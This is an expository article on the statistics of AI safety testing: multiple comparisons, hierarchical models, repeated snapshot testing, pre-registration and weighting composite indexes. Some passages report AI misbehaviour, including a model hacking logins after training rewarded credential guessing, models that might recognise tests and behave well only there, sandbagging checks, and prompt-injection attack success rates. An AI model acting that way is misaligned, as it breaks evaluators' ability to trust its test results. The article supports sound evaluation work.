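Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested the claim on 201,600 simulated datasets with 5, 10 or 20 groups. They made some pairs of groups exactly equal and counted how often the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The chance of at least one false difference could exceed 5% when pooling was weak or moderate, even when the sample sizes were only slightly unequal. Stronger pooling reduced false differences but caused the models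 to miss more real ones.

Gelman might reply that exactly equal groups don't exist, but that is less convincing for safety tests, where many true failure rates could be practically zero. Batteries also tend to have tests of very different lengths, and a few very bad results can make the estimated spread so large that the other tests are barely shrunk. Hierarchical models reduce false alarms, but they don't guarantee any particular error rate.

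The method also assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data the analyst has no reason to expect one test's rate to be higher than another's. This is plausible for the same treatment at eight sites but much less so for tests of weapons, flattery and political bias, and Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes from disparate domains take more work to model. The analysis also covers only the comparisons that someone includes in it. The blog post *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes Gelman joking about having written the paper and then spending "lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons".

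### Adverse events in drug trials

Berry and Berry's *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety* (2004) applies the idea to adverse events in drug trials, the same problem that double FDR addresses. The model has three levels: events, body systems and the trial as a whole. For each event it estimates θ, the difference in log-odds between treated and untreated patients, where the log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In body system b,

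θ = 0 with probability π_b, and otherwise θ ~ N(μ_b, σ_b²).

The first part lets the drug have exactly no effect on some events. An AI evaluator could replace the untreated patients with the old model, the treated patients with the new model, and the body systems with kinds of harm.

Grieve, in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, fits this model to one of the vaccine trials that Mehrotra and Heyse had used, with 40 kinds of event in eight body systems. Some of the results are:

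| Event | Vaccine group (148 children) | Control group (132) | p-value | Probability of a real increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.0025 | 0.98 |
| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.58 |
| Diarrhoea | 24 | 10 | 0.029 | 0.52 |
| Crying | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Measles-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.33 |

Rash has the second-smallest p-value of the 40, but its probability is only 0.58 because most of the eight other events in its body system show little sign of an increase. In a version of the model that doesn't allow for an effect of exactly zero, the probability is 0.997. Crying has far weaker evidence than measles-like rash but gets about the same probability, because it shares a body system with irritability. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the same cause would produce crying and irritability, and we can't tell that from the counts.

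Carragher (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, checked the model on simulated trials where the true answer was known. The results for 500 trials with 450 patients per group, each with nine real increases, were:

| Method | Real increases found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4,374 | 126 | 682 |
| Bonferroni | 3,258 | 1,242 | 12 |
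| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4,022 | 478 | 114 |
| Double FDR | 4,317 | 183 | 72 |
| Berry and Berry | 4,303 | 197 | 9 |
| Same, without an exact zero | 4,492 | 8 | 582 |

Berry and Berry's model raised fewer false alarms than Bonferroni and missed less than a sixth as many real increases. The simulation suited the model, though, because seven of the nine real increases were in one body system and the other two shared a second, so no real increase was alone in its group. The methods differed less when Carragher simulated events that were independent of each other. The last row shows that the hierarchical model was almost as prone to false alarms as no correction at all when it didn't allow for exact zeros.

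In *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals*, Xia, Ma and Carlin extend the model to events per year of observation. A similar version could compare AI agents that run for different lengths of time.

### Hierarchical models for AI evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this kind of analysis, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). Its models nest repeated attempts within questions, questions within benchmarks, and benchmarks within broader domains. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues recommend the method especially for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results each. They also say that it needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons, but Ogle and colleagues found in simulations that this does not always hold.

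The examples use capability benchmarks instead of safety tests. On 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, the method gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 95% intervals of 44–49% and 83–85%. The conventional error bars that the paper compares these with are much narrower because they extend only one standard error each way. Ordinary 95% intervals would be 44–50% and 83–85%, so pooling barely changed the intervals. In a comparison with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, the hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests both showed GPT-4o doing better on the same two, as one would expect with this much data.

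The overall score did change. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them are about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is roughly two-thirds, midway between the two domain scores. Averaging those two scores would have a similar effect, as the paper partly acknowledges.

The third example is more relevant to agents. It uses 11,650 results from four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. Models usually passed a task every time or failed it every time. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted the data better than a statistical model that didn't. Safety evaluators who run each scenario several times should expect the same pattern, and this may be the paper's most useful finding for them.

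Two details of *HiBayES* would be risky to copy into safety work. In the first two examples, the prior expects domains to differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, which thousands of questions can override but a small test can't. If the spread were 0.1 around an average failure rate of 2%, the estimate for a test with ten failures in 100 prompts would shrink from 10% to about 2.2%. *HiBayES* also treats two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose the old model fails on 40 of 2,000 prompts and the new one on 2 of 40. Their separate 95% intervals are about 1.5–2.7% and 1.4–16.5%, so they would count as equivalent even though the new model could be several times worse. A noninferiority test with a fixed margin avoids this mistake.

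In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report analyses 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

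For the second kind of accuracy, they compare simple averages with mixed models, which treat the difficulty of the questions as draws from a common distribution. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the two methods gave similar estimates, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. It may be harder to achieve on safety tests, because a handful of failures gives little information about how difficulty varies.

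Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the table-reading task, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. They were less consistent on each question in the logical fallacies task. The distinction also matters for safety, because a 2% failure rate could mean that one prompt in 50 causes a failure every time, which an attacker could reuse and a developer could fix, or that every prompt causes a failure once in 50 attempts.

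## Testing many model versions and choosing among analyses

The corrections described so far count only the tests in the final table, but most testing happens before that table exists. Developers save snapshots of the model during training, run a battery on many of them, adjust the training and release a version that does well. They also choose how to run and analyse each test, sometimes after seeing results.

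Developers normally test several versions of a model before release. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 throughout post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and by default reports results for the final snapshot. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tested several snapshots with safety training, several without it, and the release candidate. The automated safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) come from the development phase, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also mentions evaluations during development. Testing early is sensible because it gives developers time to fix problems, but it makes a passing result weaker evidence of safety.

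### Passing by luck

Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing a battery. If a developer tests ten such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer then releases a version that passed and reports only its result, readers see a single test with a 5% error rate.

The size of the problem depends on the kind of test. Take the earlier 500-item tests with a limit of 1%, and versions that all fail on 2% of prompts:

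| Versions tested independently | At least one passes the clearance test | At least one passes the alarm test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.8% |

Luck alone will rarely get a clearly bad model through a clearance test, but an alarm test is almost useless after ten attempts.

Real snapshots aren't independent, because neighbouring ones behave alike and developers often test them on the same items. If the random errors in ten normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 40% chance of at least one lucky pass falls to about 25%, and at 0.9 it falls to about 12%. Lucky passes then come in clusters, as correlated false alarms do, so several passing snapshots in a row are much weaker confirmation than they seem. A developer who makes large changes between versions, or tests each on new items, has more chances of getting a lucky pass.

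Selecting the best-scoring version also makes the reported score look better than the version's true performance. If ten versions all have a true failure rate of 2% and the developer picks the one with the lowest measured rate on its own 500 prompts, that measured rate will average about 1.1%.

Pooling snapshots also makes rare problems in the final model easier to miss, because fewer of the sampled transcripts come from that model. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, meaning deliberately hiding its abilities, in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the sample mixed two partly trained snapshots with the final one and other material. If a quarter of the transcripts came from the final model, a problem that occurs in 1% of its transcripts would have an 8% chance of not appearing in the sample.

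### Does a pass still count as evidence?

Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In a passage that Gruber (2025) quotes, Anthropic reports that none of the snapshots it tested showed significant signs of systematic deception.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that year that test results used to guide training are no longer an independent check. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes most of the tests, the released version will have passed them whether or not it is safe. A model could pass because it recognises tests and behaves well only in them, or because it has learned to treat the tested situations as special cases. With many versions tested, one could also pass by chance. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early snapshot and advised against deploying it, but never tested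 the released model. As a remedy, nostalgebraist wanted more outside testing and a set of tests that is kept out of development and run only on the final version.

A reported pass is weaker evidence of safety when it was selected from more attempts. Suppose a safe model passes a round of tests 80% of the time and an unsafe one passes 5% of the time. If there is only one round, a pass is 16 times as likely from a safe model. If readers know only that at least one of ten independent rounds produced a pass, the ratio drops to 2.5, because a safe model would almost certainly have passed at least once and an unsafe one would have done so 40% of the time. The ratio approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, until a pass provides almost no evidence of safety. Developers could therefore preserve much of the evidence by reporting how many versions they tested and how each one did.

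Two people who had worked on the assessment replied. One said that it consisted mostly of adaptive searches for bad behaviour, which are harder to train against than a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic had also done little to train against some behaviours. It didn't train specifically against blackmail, for example, because nobody understood the cause and the only available fix seemed too narrow. The same person conceded that training until the searches find nothing would bring the problem back. The other said that the team had not kept any test unused until the end, but had taken into account which tests had informed training, and argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up earlier.

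These replies answer the objection fairly well for behaviours that Anthropic only observed, but they don't answer it for behaviours that Anthropic trained against, such as compliance with harmful requests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a 2026 critique of a later card, makes the broader complaint that some of the card's reassurance relies on evaluations or comparisons that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt.

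### Training towards the test

Lucky selection and real training towards a test can produce the same score. A larger sample corrects for luck, but only prompts from new situations can reveal that the training was narrow. Suppose a model fails on 4% of prompts in each of ten equally common situations, and the battery covers three of them. Targeted training cuts the failure rate in those three to 0.5%. The model has improved, but its overall failure rate is still about 3%, six times the rate measured on the battery. Fresh prompts from the same three situations would give 0.5% again, however many the evaluator used.

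An evaluator can look for each effect in turn. If the released model does worse on new prompts of the same kinds, the likely causes are luck or memorised prompts. If it does even worse on new kinds of situations, the training was probably too narrow.

Anthropic's September card describes a new test that was informative. Some of the computer tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and training inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic then built a test from environments that had not shown this fault. Every production Claude model tried to guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. For future training, Anthropic removed the faulty environments and added others that discourage hacking. That was the right response, but it makes the test less independent of the next model's training,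 so a better score will need checking in new situations.

Anthropic tries to keep training and testing apart. Unless marked otherwise, the tests in its alignment assessment share no tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training, and many cover behaviour that training doesn't directly target. A separate test of browser agents uses 110 environments that models never see in training. These measures protect against memorised prompts, but a developer who sees the scores can still choose a version that scored well by chance.

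Google described a stricter division for its first Gemini models. HackerNoon's *Gemini*, a reprint from the original paper, distinguishes development evaluations, which the model team used to improve scores, from assurance evaluations, which used strictly held-out data. A group outside the model team ran the assurance evaluations, usually at the end of key milestones or training runs, and gave the team only high-level findings.

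### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

A single model can also produce many different results, because evaluators have to choose the prompt format, the judge, the threshold, which items to exclude and which number to put first. With two options for each, there are 32 possible analyses. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing each one, and the results have a correlation of 0.8, the chance that it passes at least one is about 22%. Preferring a choice because its result looks better is enough to create this problem, even if nobody tries all 32 analyses.

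Anthropic's September card has a good example of how much such choices can matter. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan also built a stronger version. These are the success rates with the models' extended thinking on and without the safeguards that look for injections:

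| Model | Earlier attacker, attempts | Earlier attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Measured per attempt, Opus 5 ranks second best against the earlier attacker and worst against the stronger one. Counting scenarios instead of attempts raises the earlier attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9% to 78%. Another safeguard had redirected 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, and no attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A developer could therefore truthfully report a success rate of 0%, 9% or 78% for the same run. Anthropic reports all three, along with results for the stronger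 attacker, which will be its main coding benchmark from now on.

Checking results after the fact can also introduce bias. Gemini 3 Pro's automated score for image-to-text safety was 3.1 points worse than its predecessor's. Google DeepMind reviewed flagged content by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Checking the severity of failures is reasonable, but reviewing only flagged answers can lower the measured failure rate and never raise it. Suppose a judge flags 20 answers, eight of them wrongly, and misses eight real failures. The true count is 20, but a review of only the flagged answers would reduce the reported count to 12. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

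### Fixed plans, split data and sealed items

Pre-registration is the easiest remedy. Before the release candidate exists, the developer writes down the items, prompt format, judge, limit, exclusions and headline metric, and deposits the plan where any later change would be visible. This reduces flexibility, which matters when the plan contains a mistake. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. A developer that finds an error like that should depart from the plan, but should publish both the planned and the corrected result.

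A plan can also leave important choices open. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran part of a pre-registered experiment on how quickly monitors detect a change in the inputs to safety classifiers. Leong reports that the interaction between the classifier and the type of change explained 19% of the variation in detection delay when the analysis left out incomplete cases, but only 2–3% when it handled them differently.

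Splitting the data between search and confirmation, as Madras and colleagues did, helps when the evaluator doesn't yet know what to look for. Near-copies of a prompt should stay in the same half. But splitting reduces the power of the final test. In the earlier alarm test, with a limit of 2% and a true rate of 4%, using only 200 of the 400 prompts cuts power from about 73% to 55%.

For a release decision, the best protection is a set of test items that the developer has never seen. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical way to do this with a Gemini Flash Lite model. The test runs in a secure computing environment where Google can't see the prompts and the outside evaluator can't see the model's weights. This prevents training on the prompts, but a developer who is allowed to submit ten versions and see each score can still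 choose one that scored highest by chance.

Sealed items also become less reliable once their results influence development. If a developer uses a failed candidate's results to fix it, the evaluator should test the next candidate on new items, which is expensive for long agent tasks. Even with new items, three unacceptable candidates that each have a 5% chance of passing have a 14% chance of producing at least one pass.

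### Error budgets for repeated testing

To limit that chance, the evaluator can divide the 5% among the candidates in advance. One simple scheme gives half of the remaining budget to each new candidate, so the total never exceeds 5% however many there are. For a clearance test with a limit of 1%, it works like this:

| Candidate | Significance level | New items needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|
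| 1 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 437 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 505 |
| 4 | 0.3125% | 574 |

A single test at the full 5% would need 299 items. Each failed candidate adds about 69 items to the next test, a modest increase for keeping the guarantee.

Alpha spending applies the same idea to repeated looks at growing data on one model. Testing at the two-sided 5% level at each of five equally spaced looks raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. With alpha spending, the evaluator plans how fast to use up a total of 5% across the looks. The O'Brien–Fleming design, common in drug trials, sets levels of roughly 0.0005%, 0.13%, 0.84%, 2.3% and 4.1% for five looks. Stopping early therefore requires overwhelming evidence, and the final look loses little power.

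An e-process, a running version of the e-values described earlier, removes the need to plan the looks. Leong uses one that multiplies a starting stake of 1 by

1 + λₜ(Tₜ − μ₀)

after each observation Tₜ. Here μ₀ is the average under the null hypothesis, and λₜ is the size of the bet, which the evaluator fixes before seeing Tₜ. If the observations are bounded and the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The evaluator can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any time.

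For a clearance test with a 1% limit, the evaluator could bet on a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each acceptable answer multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, and each failure divides it by ten. The stake reaches 20 after 332 answers without a failure, or 587 with one, whereas tests with a fixed sample size need 299 and 473. If the developer changes the model, the stake must return to 1 so that good results from the old version don't help clear the new one. The versions must also share the 5%, as in the table.

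The guarantee also requires a known μ₀, as Leong acknowledges. Leong instead estimated μ₀ from 500 scores that also made up the monitored data before the change.

LORD and SAFFRON control the FDR for tests that arrive one at a time, when the evaluator must decide on each before seeing the next. They suit monitoring after release, or a growing list of suspected problems. In LORD, each test uses a shrinking share of a starting budget, and each discovery adds to the budget. Suppose the target FDR is 5%, the starting budget is 2.5%, and the shares are one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on. The first three tests get significance levels of 1.25%, 0.63% and 0.31%. If the second test produces a discovery, the third gets 1.56%.

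SAFFRON uses budget only for p-values above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, it uses double the usual amount for those and none for the rest. This saves budget when many behaviours have really failed, but wastes it when most are well within their limits, because their p-values are usually high.

The standard FDR guarantees for LORD and SAFFRON assume independent p-values, so an evaluator can't simply rerun the same prompts on every snapshot. The online form of e-BH allows dependence, but Madras and colleagues point out that it needs weights fixed in advance. LORD and SAFFRON are also risky for clearance tests because easy passes on tone would loosen the significance threshold for a later claim about weapons, much as adding easy tests to the list does with BH.

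### The reusable holdout

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to consult the same held-out data many times. The developer works with one set of items, and a computer keeps a second set hidden. When the developer asks for a snapshot's failure rate, the computer compares the rates on the two sets. If they are close, it returns only the rate on the working set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden set's rate with some random noise and counts this answer toward a fixed limit. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the developer learns very little about individual items.

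In one experiment, the labels were random, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Repeatedly using an ordinary holdout set produced an apparent accuracy of more than 60%, while the reusable holdout correctly gave about 50%.

The method works poorly for rare failures. Suppose the threshold is four percentage points, the noise is about one, and the limit on the failure rate is 1%. If a snapshot fails on 1% of the working items and 4% of the guarded ones, the computer will usually report 1%, even though the guarded rate is four times the limit. A smaller threshold with less noise would detect the difference, but it would need far more guarded items to keep the same protection. A developer with that many items would do better to divide them into sealed sets and use a new set for each release candidate.

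## Putting scores on a common scale and weighting them

A developer who has fixed the analysis in advance and run it on sealed items still has dozens of separate results. To turn them into a composite index, one number for the whole battery, someone has to put the scores on a common scale, weight them and combine them. The usual index is a weighted average,

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

where xᵢ is the scaled score on test i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

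### Deciding what the index measures

The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who rank countries. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, an index of how economically organisations use AI, still call it the most comprehensive reference. It recommends ten steps:

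1. Define what the index is meant to measure.
2. Select the data.
3. Deal with missing values.
4. Study how the scores relate to each other.
5. Put the scores on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Check how far the result depends on these choices.
8. Go back to the individual scores to see what drives the result.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results.

The first step is to decide what the index measures, which is easy to skip when the scores already exist. A safety index could measure how much harm a model would do as released, how much it could do without its safeguards, or how much the developer's safety training has achieved. It could also rate companies instead of models, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does. A model that knows a lot about pathogens but reliably refuses to share that knowledge would do well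 on the first measure and badly on the second, so an index that averages both kinds of test has no clear meaning.

In the third step, Wong and colleagues score each organisation on whatever metrics it has, which is reasonable for their purpose. But in a safety index, the same rule would let a developer improve a model's score by skipping a test the model would probably fail.

### Four ways to rescale a score

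Failure rates, ten-point ratings and numbers of successful attacks can't be added directly. The OECD describes nine ways to make scores comparable, and these are the main ones:

| Scaling | Formula | Depends on the other models? |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − min) / (max − min) | yes, on the best and worst |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | yes, on all of them |
| Rank | position of x in the list | yes, on their order |
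| Distance to a reference | x / reference value | no, if the reference is fixed |

Min-max scaling gives the lowest score a 0 and the highest a 1. For failure rates, where lower is better, the evaluator uses (max − x) / (max − min) instead. Suppose an evaluator scales two tests this way, weights them equally and compares models A, B and C. Then a very bad model, D, joins the comparison:

| Model | Harmful answers about weapons | Deceptive answers | Index without D | Index with D |
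|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| B | 3% | 6% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| C | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| D | 41% | 10% | – | 0.00 |

B overtakes A, although neither model has changed. Adding D shrinks the gap between 1% and 3% on weapons from the whole scale to a twentieth of it, so B's higher rate of harmful answers hardly affects the ranking. A developer whose model is weak on one test therefore benefits when the comparison includes a model that does much worse on that test.

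Z-scores produce the same reversal in this example. Ranks keep A ahead of B, but they treat the gap between 1% and 3% the same as a gap between 1% and 30%. Adding other models can also still change the order. For example, adding a model with rates of 4% and 7% would put B first.

Some index builders trim outliers before scaling. The Environmental Sustainability Index, for example, moved values outside the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to those limits. That makes sense if outliers are probably measurement errors, but in a safety battery an extreme value may be the most important result.

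Dividing by a fixed reference value avoids the problem, because a new model doesn't affect the scores of the others. However, a ratio only makes sense if the scale has a true zero. The OECD shows that a country's index can rise over time when temperatures are in Celsius and fall when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. Failure rates have a true zero, but judges' ratings don't. On a scale from 1 to 10, a rating of 4 is twice a rating of 2, but if the same scale ran from 0 to 9, the ratings would be 3 and 1, and the first would be three times the second.

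### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots relative to a reference. It covers twelve hazards, such as violent crime, hate and indiscriminate weapons, and the official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain, a group of judge models decides which responses violate the benchmark's rules. The score S is the percentage of violating responses, and the grade depends mostly on the ratio of S to the reference system's score:

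| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | ratio of at most 0.5 |
| Good | ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | ratio of 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference using the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It takes the worse of their two scores, separately for the overall grade and for each hazard, so at least two accessible systems always get a Good or better.

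The overall grade pools the responses to all prompts instead of averaging the hazard grades, so it can hide a poor result on one hazard. Suppose there are twelve hazards with 1,000 prompts each, and the reference system fails on 1% of the prompts for each hazard. A chatbot that fails on 5% of the weapons prompts and 0.5% of the prompts for each other hazard has 105 violations, against 120 for the reference. Its overall grade is Good, even though its grade for weapons is Poor.

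The reverse can also happen, because the reference for each hazard is the worse of two systems' failure rates. If one accessible system fails on 1% of hate prompts and 3% of privacy prompts, and the other fails on 3% of hate prompts and 1% of privacy prompts, the reference is 3% for each hazard but 2% for the two together. A chatbot that fails on 4.4% of both would be Good on each hazard and Fair overall.

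Hazard grades are also unstable when violations are rare. Suppose the reference has two violations in 1,000 prompts on one hazard, and a chatbot's true violation rate is 0.2%. By chance, the chatbot's grade would be Excellent 41% of the time, Good 27%, Fair 31% and Poor 2%.

Ghosh and colleagues consider judge errors a larger problem. They tuned the judges to miss few violations, which produces many false flags, and argue that the effect on grades is limited because the reference has the same bias. This is only partly right, because false flags pull every ratio towards 1. If the judges catch every violation but wrongly flag 1% of acceptable responses, a chatbot with a true rate of 6% looks only 2.3 times as bad as a reference with a true rate of 2%, and gets a Fair instead of a Poor. At that rate of false flags, no chatbot could get an Excellent.

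A relative grade also needs a date, because the reference can change. If the reference improves from 2% to 1%, an unchanged chatbot with a rate of 2.5% drops from Good to Fair. MLCommons intends the standard to rise in this way. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says that Good means a competitive level of safety given the state of the art, and that good grades don't mean a system is free of risk.

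MLCommons called the benchmark v1.1 in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* (2025), but its mid-2026 overview lists the safety benchmark as v1.0, with public results in English and French. A draft jailbreak benchmark, v0.5, measures how much safety declines under attack. The safety grades assume a user with at most moderate knowledge, so they provide little evidence about safety against skilled attackers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models got Good or Very Good grades in normal use, but that jailbreak attempts lowered the safety of every model tested.

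### Choosing the weights

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights determines how large a gain on one score offsets a loss on the other. If weapons has a weight of 0.2 and tone 0.1, a two-point gain on tone makes up for a one-point loss on weapons. Geometric means and floors limit this compensation, but the weights still affect the index. The OECD points out that people usually choose weights to express importance, although in an average the weights express trade-offs.

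Equal weights are the most common choice. An evaluator who uses them assumes that one scaled point is worth the same on every test. This is a strong assumption for a battery like Anthropic's, where biological weapons and warmth would each get one-sixtieth of the weight. Each test's weight also depends on how the evaluator groups the tests. If there are nine tests of tone and one of weapons, the weapons test gets 10% of the weight when all ten tests are weighted equally, but 50% when the two groups are.

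Having experts set the weights makes the value judgement explicit. In the budget method, each expert divides 100 points among the tests, and the evaluator averages the results. The OECD considers this workable for up to ten or twelve items. It recommends choosing experts on the whole subject instead of specialists in one component, who might favour their own field. In another method, experts compare the tests in pairs. This reveals inconsistent judgements, but 60 dimensions would need 1,770 comparisons.

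Weights based on expected harm have the clearest meaning. If users make nᵢ requests of type i, the model fails on a share pᵢ of them, and each failure does harm hᵢ on average, the total expected harm is

H = Σ nᵢ × hᵢ × pᵢ.

The weight on each failure rate is therefore nᵢ × hᵢ, and the evaluator has to apply it to the raw rate because min-max scaling would remove the units. This weighting assumes that test prompts resemble real requests and that someone can estimate the harm. Suppose a model receives ten million health questions and 100 weapons requests a day, and each failure causes $1 of harm for health and $1 million for weapons. Weapons then gets ten times the weight of health. If the harm per weapons failure is really $10,000, health gets ten times the weight of weapons. This still seems the right approach in principle for a release decision, but the evaluator should publish results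 for a wide range of harm estimates.

Principal component analysis takes the weights from the data. The first principal component is the combination of scores with the largest variance across models, for weights whose squares add up to 1. For two standardised scores with correlation ρ, the variance is

w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂,

so scores that rise and fall together produce more variance than unrelated ones. Suppose two jailbreak tests have a correlation of 0.7 and a weapons test is unrelated to both. The first component gives the jailbreak tests weights of 0.71 each and the weapons test a weight of zero. The method assumes that whatever varies together is what the index should measure. It rewards redundancy, and it has no information about which harms are worse.

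More elaborate versions keep several components, but their weights can depend heavily on how the components are extracted. In an OECD example on countries' technology, university enrolment gets a weight of 0.16 with one standard extraction method and 0.02 with another.

"Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each system the weights that suit it best. For system o, a computer solves

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢₒ, subject to Σ wᵢxᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every system j and wᵢ ≥ 0.

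Economists introduced the method for comparing countries, which may legitimately have different priorities. Wong and colleagues used it to score 39 organisations on three metrics. Seven got a perfect score of 1, several by putting nearly all their weight on one metric. In a safety index, the model with the warmest tone could get a perfect score however it handled weapons requests. An evaluator can require a minimum weight for each test, but then choosing the minimums is most of the work. The method is a poor fit for safety, because which harms count shouldn't depend on a developer's strengths.

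### A stated weight is not an influence

Even carefully chosen weights may not have the intended effect. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, in *Ratings and rankings* (2011; journal version 2013), measure a score's influence as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that score were the same for everyone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[I | xᵢ]) / Var(I).

If the scores are uncorrelated and have standard deviations σᵢ, this becomes

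Sᵢ = wᵢ²σᵢ² / Σ wⱼ²σⱼ².

If two uncorrelated scores have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 10, their variances are 1 and 100, so the second score supplies 100/101, or 99%, of the variance in the index. The first has half the weight but almost no effect on the ranking. The evaluator could give them equal influence by using weights of 10/11 and 1/11, or by standardising both scores and then weighting them equally. A score's contribution to the variance also grows with the square of its weight, so weights of two-thirds and one-third on the standardised scores give shares of 80% and 20%.

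*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a recent AI index by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models on 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. The models differed by up to 38.6 points in avoiding harmful behaviour and up to 15.9 points in showing helpful behaviour. If the two scores were uncorrelated and their standard deviations were in the same proportion as these ranges, avoiding harm would supply about 85% of the variance in an equally weighted average. A safety team might be happy to give avoiding harm that much influence, but it should do so deliberately.

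Paruolo and colleagues found large mismatches between the stated weights and actual influence of components in established indexes. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of one-ninth and life expectancy one-third, yet holding either constant would have removed about 80% of the index's variance. All the components were so closely correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In a university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence.

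Negative correlations between components can nearly cancel one component's influence on an index. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five components a weight of two-sevenths each, but holding one constant would have removed about two-thirds of the index's variance, and holding the other constant about a tenth or less. The same may happen with AI safety scores, since Stanford HAI reports studies in which training to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse. Changing the weights often can't solve the problem. For four of the five indexes that Paruolo and colleagues tested, no set of positive weights would have given the components their stated importance.

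Their measure is useful for rankings, but a test's influence on a ranking isn't the same as its importance for a release decision. If every model refuses every weapons request, the weapons test has no influence on the ranking, and there is no reason to change that. Standardising the scores to equalise influence can make the index worse. Suppose all the models have a true failure rate of 1% on a 200-prompt weapons test. Their measured rates will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Standardising scales this noise up to the same size as the real differences on other tests. In an equally weighted index of the weapons test and one other test uncorrelated with it, half the variance would be noise.

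### Overlapping tests

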